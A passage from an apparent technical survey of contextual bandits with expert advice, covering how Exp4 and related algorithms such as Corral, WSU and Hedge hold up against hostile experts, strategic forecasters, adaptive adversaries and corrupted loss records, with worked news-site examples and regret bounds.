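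For example, with μ = 0.7, the malicious expert could tell the truth for the first 4,900 of 10,000 rounds and lie for the other 5,100. The learning rates of the first t rounds add up to about 4.71√t. In the truthful phase, the honest expert is wrong in 30% of the rounds, which shifts the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights by 0.3 × 4.71 × 70, or about 99, in the malicious expert's favour. In the lying phase, the honest expert is right in 70% of the rounds, which shifts the logarithm back by 0.7 × 4.71 × (100 − 70), also about 99. The malicious expert therefore keeps nearly all of the weight until close to the end, and the learner's total loss is about 5,000 instead of 3,000, which is close to the upper limit of 1 − μ² per round.

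A learner that recalculates the weights from the totals is safe from this attack. An implementation of Exp4 that stores totals, as recommended earlier to prevent numerical underflow, already does this.

### Capturing part of the pool

*Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta, 2017) considers an attacker that controls a tenth of the experts. The honest experts answer +1 or −1 by coin flip. In each round, the attacker chooses which answer is correct, reads the honest experts' advice and then sets the advice of its own experts. The learner takes a weighted majority vote, and the run ends when the vote gives the correct answer.

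The attacker has as many of its experts as possible answer correctly while still making the vote go wrong. With 900 honest experts, the two sides typically differ by about 30 votes, so 100 controlled votes nearly always decide the result at first. If the honest votes split evenly, 49 controlled experts can answer correctly while the other 51 lie, so the controlled experts as a group do barely worse than chance.

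Without an attacker, the learner needed fewer than two rounds on average. In experiments with an attacker and 20 runs per setting, the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of experts. With 1,000 experts, the attacker's combined weight rose at first and began to fall after about 11 rounds, because some honest experts had by then built up better records through luck.

Most of this delay comes from the majority vote, which is deterministic, so the attacker can calculate the result in advance. A learner that drew an expert at random according to the weights, as Exp4 can, would be right about half the time when the vote is nearly tied. Even if all 100 controlled experts lied, about 45% of the initial weight would be on the right answer, and the learner would need a little over two rounds on average.

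Aggarwal and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker that chooses which experts to take over during the run and can reverse the advice of up to √N others in every round. The attack takes so long to compute that they could test it only on small pools, and their conjecture that the delay still grows in proportion to the pool is based on a fitted line. This attacker does threaten Exp4, because it can ensure that no expert stays honest throughout the run. The regret bound still holds, but it compares the site's performance with that of advice the attacker has altered. A site that expects its experts to be compromised one after another needs to keep at least one of them out of the attacker's reach.

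### Attacks under bandit feedback

None of these attackers faced a bandit learner. With bandit feedback, misleading advice isn't penalized in rounds when the site draws a different arm. But Exp4's loss estimates are still correct on average, so hostile experts can't avoid penalties by recommending arms that the site seldom draws.

A fixed learning rate is also a weakness in Exp4, because the algorithm's bound grows in proportion to T if η stays constant. An expert that knew the current weights could lie when its weight was high and tell the truth when it was low. To calculate the weights, it would need to know the other experts' advice, which arms the site drew and their outcomes. Keeping that log private makes the attack harder, but a learning rate suited to the length of the run limits the damage even if the log leaks.

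If exactly one of two options is right and the pool includes an inverted copy of each expert, an expert that always lies is useful because its copy is always right. With two experts, their two copies and 10,000 rounds, Exp4's expected total loss would be at most about 235, compared with 3,000 for the honest expert. Inverting an expert that lies in only 30% of rounds doesn't help, because the copy is wrong 70% of the time.

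*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) found the same pattern in a method that learns how much to trust each of several experts from their stated preferences. One expert was an adversary. When it lied consistently, its trust value became negative, so the method reversed its answers. Weaker but consistent adversaries got negative values proportionally closer to zero. When the adversary lied at random in a quarter or half of the cases, its trust value ended near zero or slightly above, so the method reduced its influence without reversing its answers. A stabilised version of the method reached the right decision in all 200 runs of every setting, while the standard version did so in about 16% to 39% of runs.

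### A learner that takes the expert at its word

Exp4 scores every expert by the losses of the arms the site draws. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) study a learner that instead treats an expert's results as evidence about the world. It starts with a list of possible models of the problem and a probability for each. It sees the expert's outcomes but not the actions that led to them, and assumes that every outcome came from the best available action. Models that make those outcomes likely gain probability. The learner then acts by Thompson sampling, drawing a model according to the current probabilities and choosing the best action in that model.

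This can be much faster than learning by trial. The tests used 500 candidate models with 50 actions each. With 2,000 outcomes from an honest expert, the learner had almost no regret from the start. In a version where the best action always gave the same result, five outcomes were enough.

A hostile expert can mislead the learner just as quickly. Suppose each false outcome is twice as likely under a wrong model as under the true one. Twenty such outcomes multiply the odds in favour of the wrong model by about a million before the learner has tried anything itself. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that once the share of misleading outcomes passes a threshold that depends on the problem, the learner becomes "confidently wrong" and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In their experiments, an expert that made random mistakes was at worst useless, but an adversarial expert that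 supplied mostly misleading outcomes left the learner with more regret than if it had seen no expert data.

They also gave the learner a way to doubt the expert. It estimates how often the expert takes each action, and in each round it learns from either the expert's outcome or its own, whichever it expects to be more informative about the best action. They tested it with 500 models, 20 actions and an expert that chose the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. When the expert's outcomes could help tell the models apart, the learner that trusted the expert had high regret throughout, while the one that could doubt the expert learned to rely on its own outcomes.

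The doubting learner relies on the assumptions that the expert can't invent outcomes and that its behavior never changes. An expert that behaves well for 1,000 rounds and then turns hostile violates the second assumption, and the researchers leave experts that change over time to future work. Exp4 needs neither assumption, but it can't use the 2,000 earlier outcomes to get a head start.

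## When experts learn or seek influence

Exp4's regret counts only the advice each expert actually gave. It therefore leaves out what the site loses when it follows an expert too rarely for that expert to learn to give better advice, or when an expert distorts its advice to gain weight.

### A good learner that never gets enough data

Suppose two rules always recommend different stories to each of 100,000 visitors. Rule A never changes and loses 0.5 per visitor on average. Rule B, which is still learning, loses 0.8 per visitor until the site has shown B's stories 2,000 times, and 0.2 after that. Following B alone would lose 21,200 in total, compared with 50,000 for A.

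Exp4 starts with equal weights and a learning rate η of 0.0026. B falls behind by 0.3 per visitor, so its weight drops and it gets fewer chances to learn. On average, the site shows B's stories only about (ln 2)/(0.3η), or 880, times before nearly abandoning B. Later retries are too rare to make up the difference.

The site's total loss is about 50,300. Its regret is about 260, well within the bound of 527, because following the advice that B actually gave would have lost 80,000. But the site lost about 29,000 more than it would have if it had followed B throughout.

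Giving every rule a minimum share of the visitors helps, but it increases regret. If a fraction γ of visits goes to a random choice among M learning rules, a rule's loss estimates can be as large as M/γ. This multiplies a typical learner's regret of √T by √(M/γ), and the random visits add up to γT more regret. The total is smallest when γ is about (M/T)^(1/3), and regret then grows as T^(2/3).

### Corral

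*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) sets the harder goal of doing nearly as well as the best learning algorithm would have done on its own. The paper calls the learners *base algorithms* and the algorithm that chooses among them the *master*.

They first prove that no master can do this for arbitrary base algorithms. In their example, there are four arms with fixed losses. Arms 1 and 2 have losses of 0.1 and 0.2 in an unknown order, and arms 3 and 4 have losses of 0.3 and 0.4, or the two pairs of losses are swapped. The first base algorithm tries arm 1 once and learns from the loss which of arms 1 and 2 is better. The second does the same with arms 3 and 4. Each needs one observation, but it must come in the first round. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses between its two arms at random forever. The master can follow only one base algorithm in that round,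 and if it follows the wrong one, it loses an extra 0.05 per round for the rest of the run.

Real learners are rarely that fragile, so Agarwal and colleagues add a *stability* condition. Suppose a base algorithm receives importance-weighted losses, calculated from the master's probability of choosing it, and let ρ be the largest value of one divided by that probability. The algorithm is stable with exponent α if its regret under this feedback is at most ρ^α times its ordinary regret R. Exp4 is stable with α = ½, so if the master always chooses it with probability at least 1%, its regret is at most ten times R.

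Their master, Corral, has a learning rate η_j for each of the M base algorithms. Each round has five steps.

1. Draw a base algorithm with the current probabilities p, choose the arm it recommends and observe the loss.
2. Send the importance-weighted loss to every base algorithm, which means zero for all but the drawn one.
3. For each base algorithm j, add η_j(ℓ̂(j) − λ) to 1/p(j), where ℓ̂(j) is its importance-weighted loss and λ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one.
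4. Mix in a fraction 1/T of uniform exploration.
5. If 1/p(j) has passed a threshold, which starts at 2M, multiply η_j by e^(1/ln T) and set the threshold to twice the current 1/p(j).

Step 3 lowers probabilities much more slowly than exponential weights do. With two algorithms and 100,000 rounds, an algorithm 3,000 losses behind has a probability of about 1 in 2,700 under Exp4 and about 1 in 16 under Corral with a starting rate of √(M/T), or 0.0045. Step 5 then raises the learning rate of an algorithm that has fallen far behind, so it can recover faster if it improves. Most online algorithms instead lower their learning rates over time.

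In the example with rules A and B, if the losses equal their averages, Corral with this rate shows B's stories for the 2,000th time after about 18,000 visitors. B overtakes A after about 34,000 visitors. The site's total loss is about 31,000, compared with 50,300 for Exp4.

### The price of matching the best learner

Leaving out constants and logarithms, Corral's regret against the best option available to a base algorithm with regret R is at most

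M/η + ηT − ρ/η + ρ^α R.

The first two terms are the usual regret from choosing among M options. The last is the extra regret the base algorithm incurs because it gets less feedback. The negative term comes from the rising learning rate. Corral gives an algorithm a low probability only when others are doing better, so by then Corral's regret relative to that algorithm has fallen.

For α = ½, the last two terms add up to at most ηR²/4, however large ρ becomes. Setting η = √M/R gives a total of order √M · R. With ten learners, the regret bound is therefore about three times the best learner's own regret. When the experts' advice is fixed, Exp4's bound grows only with √(ln N).

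Choosing this η requires knowing R for the algorithm that turns out to be best. If the site tunes η for one algorithm and the best one has three times as much regret, the bound is 9√M times the first algorithm's regret.

Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*, prove that some such knowledge is necessary in general. They also show that a master can't always achieve regret better than √T, even if one of its base algorithms has regret of only log T. Their method sends base algorithms the original rewards, so algorithms designed for ordinary feedback need no new analysis. A wrapper alternates between letting a base algorithm learn and replaying one of its earlier policies, so that the algorithm's performance doesn't deteriorate while it waits for its next turn.

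*Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) reduces the √T term in the regret to a power of log T when rewards come from fixed distributions and the best base algorithm has access to a clearly better arm than the other algorithms do.

Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, study a master that chooses among copies of Exp4 with pools of different sizes. Each copy would ideally have regret proportional to √(ln N) for its own pool. They prove that no master can achieve this for every pool at once. Instead, the site picks a number C, and the regret against a pool of N rules is of order

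max(C, (ln N)/C) · √(MKT).

With pools of 100 and 10²⁰ rules, the ideal factors are 2.1 and 6.8. Setting C to 2.1 raises the large pool's factor to 21, while setting it to 6.8 gives both pools a factor of 6.8. Exp4 with unequal starting weights has the same trade-off, and their lower bound shows that a better master algorithm can't avoid it.

Other masters rank the learners without importance-weighted probabilities. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2022) gives a master that schedules learners to keep their claimed regret bounds balanced, and drops any learner whose results contradict its claimed bound. The regret guarantee holds with high probability against an adversary, and the regret falls to order log T if rewards come from fixed distributions with a clear best policy. In experiments in *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026), a Bayesian master performed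 about as well as the best base learner.

All of these methods need learners that behave predictably when they get less data. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) considers arms whose rewards increase with use. A master that splits its rounds among several algorithms may never use any arm enough, and every master can have regret proportional to T.

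### Training experts without following them

Rule B got too little training because it learned only when the site showed its stories. If the site could score B's advice without showing it, computing power would be the limit on training. Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues (2026) study this kind of limit in *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints*, where a service can train at most M of its N models per round and uses the output of one.

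The M-LCB algorithm uses each model's record to compute a lower and an upper limit on its loss. The lower limit estimates how good the model could become, and the algorithm trains the M models with the lowest lower limits. The upper limit estimates how bad the model's advice could be now, and the service uses the trained model with the lowest upper limit. A promising but unreliable model can therefore learn without affecting users.

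If each model's own regret grows as √T, the service's regret is of order √(NT/M). Training five of ten models per round instead of one lowers it by a factor of 2.2. This bound requires that the losses come from a fixed distribution, that the service know in advance how fast each model learns, and that it can score models it didn't use. The service can score them if the correct answer appears later, as when doctors follow one model's prognosis and then compare every model's prognosis with the outcome. A news site that sees only the clicks on the featured story can't score the models it didn't use.

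### When the visitors react

The losses can also depend on the site's past choices. Suppose a site has two rules, one that always shows ordinary stories and one that always shows clickbait, and that clickbait annoys the next visitor. The table gives the average loss for each story.

| Previous story | Ordinary story now | Clickbait now |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Clickbait | 0.9 | 0.8 |

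In every round, clickbait's loss is 0.1 lower than an ordinary story's, whatever came before. But a site loses 0.8 per visitor if it always shows clickbait and 0.5 if it never does. Exp4's regret bound of 527 over 100,000 visitors means that it shows at most about 5,270 ordinary stories on average, so the site's total loss is at least 78,000, compared with 50,000 if it never showed clickbait.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure for such cases. Let ℓ_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the loss in round t after the choices a_1 to a_t. *Policy regret* is

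E[Σ_t ℓ_t(A_1, …, A_t)] − min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a, …, a).

The second term is what the learner would have lost if it had chosen arm a from the beginning. Standard regret uses ℓ_t(A_1, …, A_{t−1}, a) there, which keeps the learner's real history and changes only the current choice. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can keep its standard regret low by making every alternative look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that low regret in one sense can force high regret in the other, as in the clickbait example.

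No algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. Some arm has a probability of at least 1/K in round 1, and an adversary who knows the algorithm can identify it. Every arm has a loss of 0 in round 1. After that, every arm has a loss of 1 in every round if the learner started with the identified arm, and 0 if it didn't, whatever the learner does later. The learner's policy regret is at least (T − 1)/K on average, or about 10,000 for 10 stories and 100,000 visitors. Its standard regret is zero because all arms are equally good in every round.

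The guarantee returns if the adversary's memory is limited, meaning that the loss depends only on the current choice and the last m choices. The learner can then divide the run into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and keep to one arm within each batch. It gives its bandit algorithm the average loss of the batch as if it were a single round. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect earlier choices. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

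τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For Exp3, the best batch length grows as T^(1/3) and the policy regret as T^(2/3). In the clickbait example, m is 1, and batches of about 52 visitors give a policy regret bound of about 5,800. If visitors reacted to the last ten stories, the bound would be about 12,600.

A site that wants this guarantee against rules that vary their advice has to follow one rule throughout each batch. It then has to treat the rules as arms, so the bound grows roughly with the cube root of N. Batches also don't help much with slow learners like rule B, whose advice depends on thousands of earlier rounds.

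### Experts who want weight

An expert may care about its weight because weight brings money or prestige. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, give the example of FiveThirtyEight, a site that combined election polls and publicly scored the pollsters. The scores correlated with each pollster's influence on the combined forecast.

They study experts who forecast the probability of an event, such as rain. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. An expert who wants only to minimise this loss should report its true belief. An expert who wants a high weight may not do so, because its weight also depends on the other experts' losses.

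Suppose ten experts have equal weights, and nine of them forecast a 0% chance of rain. The tenth believes the chance is 50%. The learner multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss and then rescales the weights to sum to one. If it rains, the other nine lose a lot of weight, so a low loss gains the tenth expert more weight than it would if it stayed dry. With η = 0.5, the tenth expert maximises its expected weight by reporting about 62%. With η = 0.1, its best report is 52%, so an expert has little reason to lie when the learning rate is small.

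Exp4 also rewards unpopular advice. Suppose no story would get a click, and one expert with 5% of the weight alone recommends story 3, while the others split evenly between stories 1 and 2. Every expert's estimated loss averages 1. The lone expert's is usually zero, which raises its share of the weight, and occasionally 20, which can't take away more than its whole weight. With η = 0.2, its expected weight after the round is 5.7%. With η = 0.003, its expected gain is less than 0.01% of its starting weight.

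### Making honesty the best strategy

An algorithm is *incentive-compatible* if an expert always maximises its expected weight by reporting its true belief. Freeman and colleagues achieve this with the Weighted-Score Update (WSU):

q_{t+1}(i) = q_t(i) · (1 − η(ℓ_t(i) − Σ_j q_t(j) ℓ_t(j))),

where ℓ_t(i) is the loss of expert i's forecast. Each expert in effect bets a fraction η of its weight on doing better than the weighted average. The new weights sum to one without rescaling, so an expert's weight falls in a straight line with its own loss. The report that minimises its expected loss therefore also maximises its expected weight.

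With full information, WSU's regret is at most 2√(T ln N). For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 429, compared with 303 for Hedge. Because the experts are honest, the bound also holds against the best expert's beliefs, whereas the bounds for other algorithms cover only what the experts chose to report.

The problem is harder when the learner sees only one forecast per round. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) describes an agency that pays one forecaster per event a fixed fee to research it. The others do no research and report nothing. Each forecaster's incentive is the chance of being hired again.

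Freeman and colleagues' version for this case, WSU-UX, uses importance-weighted losses. These can be so large that the update would make a weight negative, so the algorithm mixes in uniform exploration to limit them. Its regret is at most 2(4T)^(2/3)(N ln N)^(1/3), which is about 30,900 for ten experts and 100,000 rounds. For the same numbers of experts and rounds, Exp3 with the experts as arms has a regret bound of 2,146 if they report honestly. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that no choice of settings for WSU-UX avoids this T^(2/3) growth in regret.

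Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, found that a small correction to WSU-UX gives regret that grows as √(TN ln N). WSU-UX uses a linear approximation to exponential weights, which is poor when a loss estimate is large. The correction multiplies each observed loss by 1 − η/p, where p is the probability of the chosen expert. This compensates for the error while keeping the update linear in the loss.

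The second algorithm, LB-Prod, lowers the chosen expert's weight according to the observed loss, without dividing by probabilities, and shares the lost weight among the experts in proportion to the squares of their weights. On average, the reciprocal of each weight changes nearly as it does in Corral. The bound for ten experts and 100,000 rounds is about 9,700.

In practice, encouraging honest forecasts may add less regret than these bounds suggest. Freeman and colleagues tested their algorithms on forecasts of 267 American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. WSU had almost the same regret as the multiplicative update it modifies, and WSU-UX did only slightly worse than Exp3. All the algorithms received the same forecasts, so the test doesn't show how much strategic forecasts would have hurt the ordinary algorithms.

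### Experts who plan ahead

WSU makes honesty the best strategy for experts who care only about their weight in the next round. An expert who cares about later rounds can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are tiny.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) solved this problem by choosing experts through repeated lotteries. For each past round, the algorithm picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss in that round. It then follows the expert with the fewest points, and redraws all the lotteries before the next choice. A lower loss in any round improves an expert's chances of being chosen later, so reporting honestly is its best strategy whichever future round it cares about. The proof assumes that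 experts believe the rounds are independent.

With full information, the regret grows as √(TN), up to logarithmic factors, instead of Hedge's √(T ln N). Going from 10 experts to 1,000 raises it tenfold, while Hedge's bound rises by a factor of 1.7. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any algorithm that is truthful for such experts must have a similar increase in regret, but they have not proved it. When the learner sees only the chosen expert's forecast, the regret grows as T^(2/3)N^(1/3).

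These methods assume that an expert cares only about being chosen. But a publisher might supply a rule that recommends its own stories. It profits when the site features them, and may accept a lower weight in return. Exp4's regret bound still limits the harm to the site, but none of these algorithms would make the publisher's recommendations honest.

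## When the feedback is corrupted

Exp4's regret bound applies to the losses the site records. An expert that gives false advice loses weight because the site records that visitors ignore the stories it recommends. But if someone falsifies the records, Exp4 minimizes the wrong losses.

Suppose a site uses Exp4 to choose between two rules that always recommend different stories, and it has ten million visitors. Real readers click on 4% of the first rule's stories and on none of the second's. With accurate records, Exp4 soon gives the second rule almost no weight. Now suppose that 5% of the visitors are bots that click only on the second rule's stories. The site would record 380,000 clicks if it followed the first rule on every visit and 500,000 if it followed the second. Exp4's regret bound of 5,265 clicks still holds for the recorded clicks, so on average the site follows the first rule on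 at most about 439,000 visits. It gets at most about 16,700 clicks from real readers, compared with the 380,000 it would get by always following the first rule.

A small amount of corruption does limited harm. In each round, take the largest change to any arm's loss, and let C be the sum of these changes. The records can understate the site's own loss by at most C and overstate the best expert's loss by at most C. If the corrupter commits to its changes before the site draws an arm, Exp4's regret on the true losses is therefore at most

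√(2TK ln N) + 2C.

If the second rule had only 1,000 bots instead of 500,000, they would add at most 2,000 clicks to the bound.

Paper titles that mention "corrupted expert advice" or "nasty experts" can be misleading, because these phrases usually refer to honest advice with falsified losses. The results below therefore don't cover hostile experts whose losses the site records correctly.

### Corruption when one expert is clearly best

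*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies the full-information problem. The true losses come from a fixed distribution, and the best expert's average loss is at least Δ lower than any other's. An adversary then changes the losses the learner sees. C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any expert's loss.

They prove that Hedge's regret on the true losses is of order (ln N)/Δ + C, however long the run. The proof is short if the learner knows Δ. Hedge's weights don't change if the best expert's recorded loss is subtracted from everyone's in each round. After that subtraction, the sum of squares in Hedge's bound includes only the weight on the other experts, and each square is at most 1. Every unit of weight on another expert also adds at least Δ to the true regret R, so the sum of squares is at most R/Δ. With 2C for the false records, this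 gives

R ≤ (ln N)/η + 2C + ηR/Δ.

Setting η = Δ/2 turns the last term into R/2, so R is at most (4 ln N)/Δ + 4C. For 100 experts, a gap of 0.1 and C = 500, this bound is about 2,184. Over ten million rounds, the general bound for Hedge plus 2C would be about 10,600.

The learner doesn't need to know Δ or C. Hedge achieves the same order of regret with the falling rate η_t = √(ln N / t) if it recalculates every weight from the expert's total. If it instead multiplies the old weights by a factor based on the current rate, its regret can be of order C/Δ, or 10C when Δ = 0.1.

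No algorithm can avoid the term C. Suppose one of two experts always has loss 0 and the other always has loss 1. The adversary can report a loss of 0 for both in the first C rounds, so the learner has to guess which expert is better and loses C/2 on average in those rounds.

### A separate budget for each expert

The measure C above counts only the largest change in each round. If an adversary changes 100 experts' losses by 1 in the same 1,000 rounds, C is 1,000, but if it changes each expert's losses in a separate set of 1,000 rounds, C is 100,000.

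Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, instead let the adversary change each expert's losses by up to C in total, in any rounds. One expert's true loss is always zero, and the other experts' true losses can be anything. The learner still sees a recorded loss for every expert.

If one expert is perfect and corruption changes the recorded losses by at most C in total, the best possible total loss with N experts is of order C ln N. An algorithm that achieves this picks at random among the experts whose recorded total loss is at most C, a group that always includes the perfect expert. Its total loss is at most (2C + 1) ln N + 2C, or about 15,900 for 1,024 experts and C = 1,000.

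The lower bound comes from an adversary that divides the run into phases of C rounds. In each phase, half of the experts that have been perfect so far start to lose 1 per round, but the records show no loss for them until the phase ends. The learner can't tell which half is bad, so it loses at least ½ per round on average, or about ½C log₂ N over log₂ N phases. The adversary uses its budget for each expert in only one phase, but the learner faces a new set of corrupted experts in every phase.

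Hedge does much worse if its learning rate η is a constant such as 1. The adversary first records C false losses for the perfect expert, which makes its weight tiny. It then hides the losses of the other experts one at a time, so each in turn gets most of the weight while it is failing. The learner's total loss is at least about ½ηC²/ln N. In the example with 1,024 experts, this bound is about 72,000 over 144,000 rounds, although the recorded losses make Hedge look nearly as good as the best expert.

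Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, show that the learning rate causes this problem. Hedge's true loss is at most of order

(ln N)/η + ηC² + C ln N,

so η = 1/C brings it down to C ln N. If the learner doesn't know C, it can start with a guess of 1 and run Hedge with η equal to one divided by the guess. Whenever the lowest recorded total reaches twice the guess, it raises the guess to that total and restarts with equal weights. The perfect expert's recorded total never exceeds C, so the guess doesn't either. The total loss is of order C ln C ln N.

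Sima and colleagues also prove that adjusting the rate without restarts can't match this. For any exponent β below 3/2, some level of corruption makes the loss grow at least as C^β. In their tests with 16 to 4,096 experts over 20,000 rounds, the loss grew as about C^1.03 with restarts, C^1.07 when the learner knew C, and C^1.44 with a standard adaptive rate. The proof covers only learners that multiply each weight by a factor based on that round's rate. It doesn't apply to learners that recalculate the weights from the totals, which is the safer method in Amir and colleagues' analysis.

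If the best expert has a true loss of L* and the learner knows both L* and C, the regret is at most of order √(C(C + L*) ln N) + C ln N. With 1,024 experts, L* = 10,000 and C = 100, this is about 3,300 before constants, compared with about 260 for √(L* ln N), the usual rate without corruption. A per-expert budget can therefore add far more regret than the 2C from the simple argument.

### How to steer a bandit algorithm

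With bandit feedback, an attacker can make a learner choose a particular arm by changing only a small share of the losses it observes. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) points out that the learner never sees the original losses, so it behaves as if the altered losses were real, and its regret guarantee holds for the altered losses. The attacker only has to alter the losses so that its preferred arm is the best.

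Suppose the loss is the fraction of a story that a visitor leaves unread. A publisher's story has an average loss of 0.6, and the best rule's stories average 0.3. One of the site's 100 rules always recommends the publisher's story. The attacker changes the recorded loss to 1 whenever the site shows any other story, and does not change the losses recorded for the publisher's story.

In the altered records, each visitor who sees a story other than the one the publisher's rule picks adds 0.4 to the site's average regret against that rule. Exp4's regret bound for 10 stories and ten million visitors is about 30,350, so on average at most 75,900 visitors see another story. The attacker alters fewer than 1% of the records, yet the site's true loss is almost twice that of its best rule.

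An algorithm with a smaller regret bound is easier for an attacker to steer. If the bound were half as large, the attacker would need to alter at most half as many records. But the attacker cannot make the site show a story that no rule in Exp4's pool recommends.

The attack is harder if the publisher's story always has a loss of 1, because the attacker also has to lower that story's recorded loss by a small amount that shrinks over time. Against an algorithm whose regret grows as √T, the total change to the records grows as T^(3/4). Ma and Zhou prove that no attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm can achieve a lower rate. In their experiments, the attacks succeeded against Exp3 and a version of it designed to resist corruption.

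Low regret on the true losses doesn't always prevent steering either. If two products are equally popular, the site has no regret when it recommends only one of them, so that product's seller can gain all the exposure without violating any regret guarantee.

Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove a similar result for contextual learners when each arm's reward is a linear function of the context. The attacker replaces the rewards of all but its preferred arms with random noise that averages zero. Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T then chooses the preferred arms in nearly every round. The attack is hard to detect because the false rewards look like ordinary rewards from unpopular arms. A site that already has data on each story can check for the attack by comparing the old and new averages.

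They also show that an attacker can mislead LinUCB by changing only the context, for example by altering a visitor's browsing history. Exp4 doesn't use the context directly, so a false context affects it only through the experts' advice. Its regret bound still holds for the advice the experts give, but the false context may mislead all of them at once.

### Corruption before and after the draw

The attacks above change the record after the site has chosen a story. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, show how much stronger an attacker becomes by acting after the choice, in a setting with K arms, random rewards and no experts.

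Suppose one of ten stories gets a click from everyone and the others get none. An attacker that has to act before the draw must hide the good story's clicks in every round, including rounds in which the site shows another story. With 1,000 changes, it can do this for 1,000 rounds. An attacker that acts after the draw needs to make a change only when the site shows the good story. It can hide the first 1,000 clicks, so the site has to try each story more than 1,000 times to be sure of finding the good one. If the good story's position is random, the site loses at least about 4,500 clicks on average. In general, the unavoidable loss is of order KC, where C now counts only the changes the attacker makes.

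Wang and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √(KT ln T) + KC when C is known. It tries all the remaining arms equally often. After n tries of an arm, the attacker can have shifted its average reward by at most C/n, so the algorithm drops an arm only when chance and a shift of that size together could not explain its low average.

A learner that doesn't know the attacker's budget C is much more vulnerable. If its regret without an attack is of order √T, an attacker with a budget of order √T can make its regret grow in proportion to T. For unknown C, the best regret bound Wang and colleagues give is √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors.

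Exp4 is also vulnerable because it divides each observed loss by the probability of the drawn arm. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain that an attacker can wait until the learner draws a rare arm and alter only that record. If the site shows a good story with probability 0.01, one false loss adds 100 to the story's estimated total. At the learning rate for 10 stories, 100 rules and 100,000 visitors, 15 false losses would cut a rule's weight to about a hundredth if the rule recommends that story. Fewer would be enough in practice, because each false loss lowers the story's probability and so makes the next one count for more.

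The cap on loss estimates in Exp4-IX limits the damage when the probability is extremely low, but it has no noticeable effect at 0.01.

### Which methods cover which problems

Few methods both resist corruption and, like Exp4, work with any kind of expert. Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023) build one from Exp4 in *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond*. Their method picks one expert as a candidate and uses an algorithm related to Corral to choose between following the candidate and running Exp4 on the rest of the pool. If it follows some other expert in more than half of the rounds over a long enough period, it restarts with that expert as the candidate.

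Its regret is of order √(KT ln N) for any losses. If one expert is better than all the others by Δ on average, apart from corruption C, the regret is of order

(K ln N ln T)/Δ + √(C (K ln N ln T)/Δ).

Dann and colleagues measure regret on the losses after corruption, so the second term is consistent with the lower bound for Hedge, which grows in proportion to C. Their measure is right if the changes are real, for example if visitors' tastes shift for a day. If the changes come from a click farm, the bound on regret for the true losses needs a further term of order C.

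For ten million visitors, 10 stories, 100 rules and a gap of 0.1, the first term is about 7,400 before constants, compared with about 21,500 for √(KT ln N). With 1,000 false records, the second term adds about 2,700. The method requires a single best expert, so the improved bound doesn't apply if two experts tie for best.

*Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) shows that Exp4 can get a similar guarantee without the extra mechanisms if its learning rates follow a suitable schedule. The bound has an additional logarithmic factor but is smaller when the experts agree. The proof assumes that each expert gives the same advice in every round.

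Other methods assume something about how rewards depend on the context. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner knows a class of functions containing the true reward function. Its method gives less weight to observations in unfamiliar situations, where a false reward could do the most damage. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) also handles general classes of reward functions. It counts the corrupted rounds, in which the adversary can change the context as well as the rewards, and uses their number to set how much the learner explores.

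Most of the sharpest results apply only when rewards are linear in d features. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) introduced the uncertainty weighting that Ye and colleagues extended. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) also handles rewards with occasional extreme values. Kato and Ito (2023), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Linear Contextual Bandits*, allow the linear function to change adversarially, but the learner must know the distribution of contexts. Like Dann and colleagues, they measure regret on the corrupted losses.

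Di and Gu also let an adversary change the linear function in every round, and their attacker sees the drawn arm before acting. The set of arms must stay fixed, and the learner must know C.

The table omits constants and logarithms of T. Regret is always measured on the true losses, and C follows each paper's own definition.

| Method | What it covers | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Exp4 | Any pool of experts | √(KT ln N) + C |
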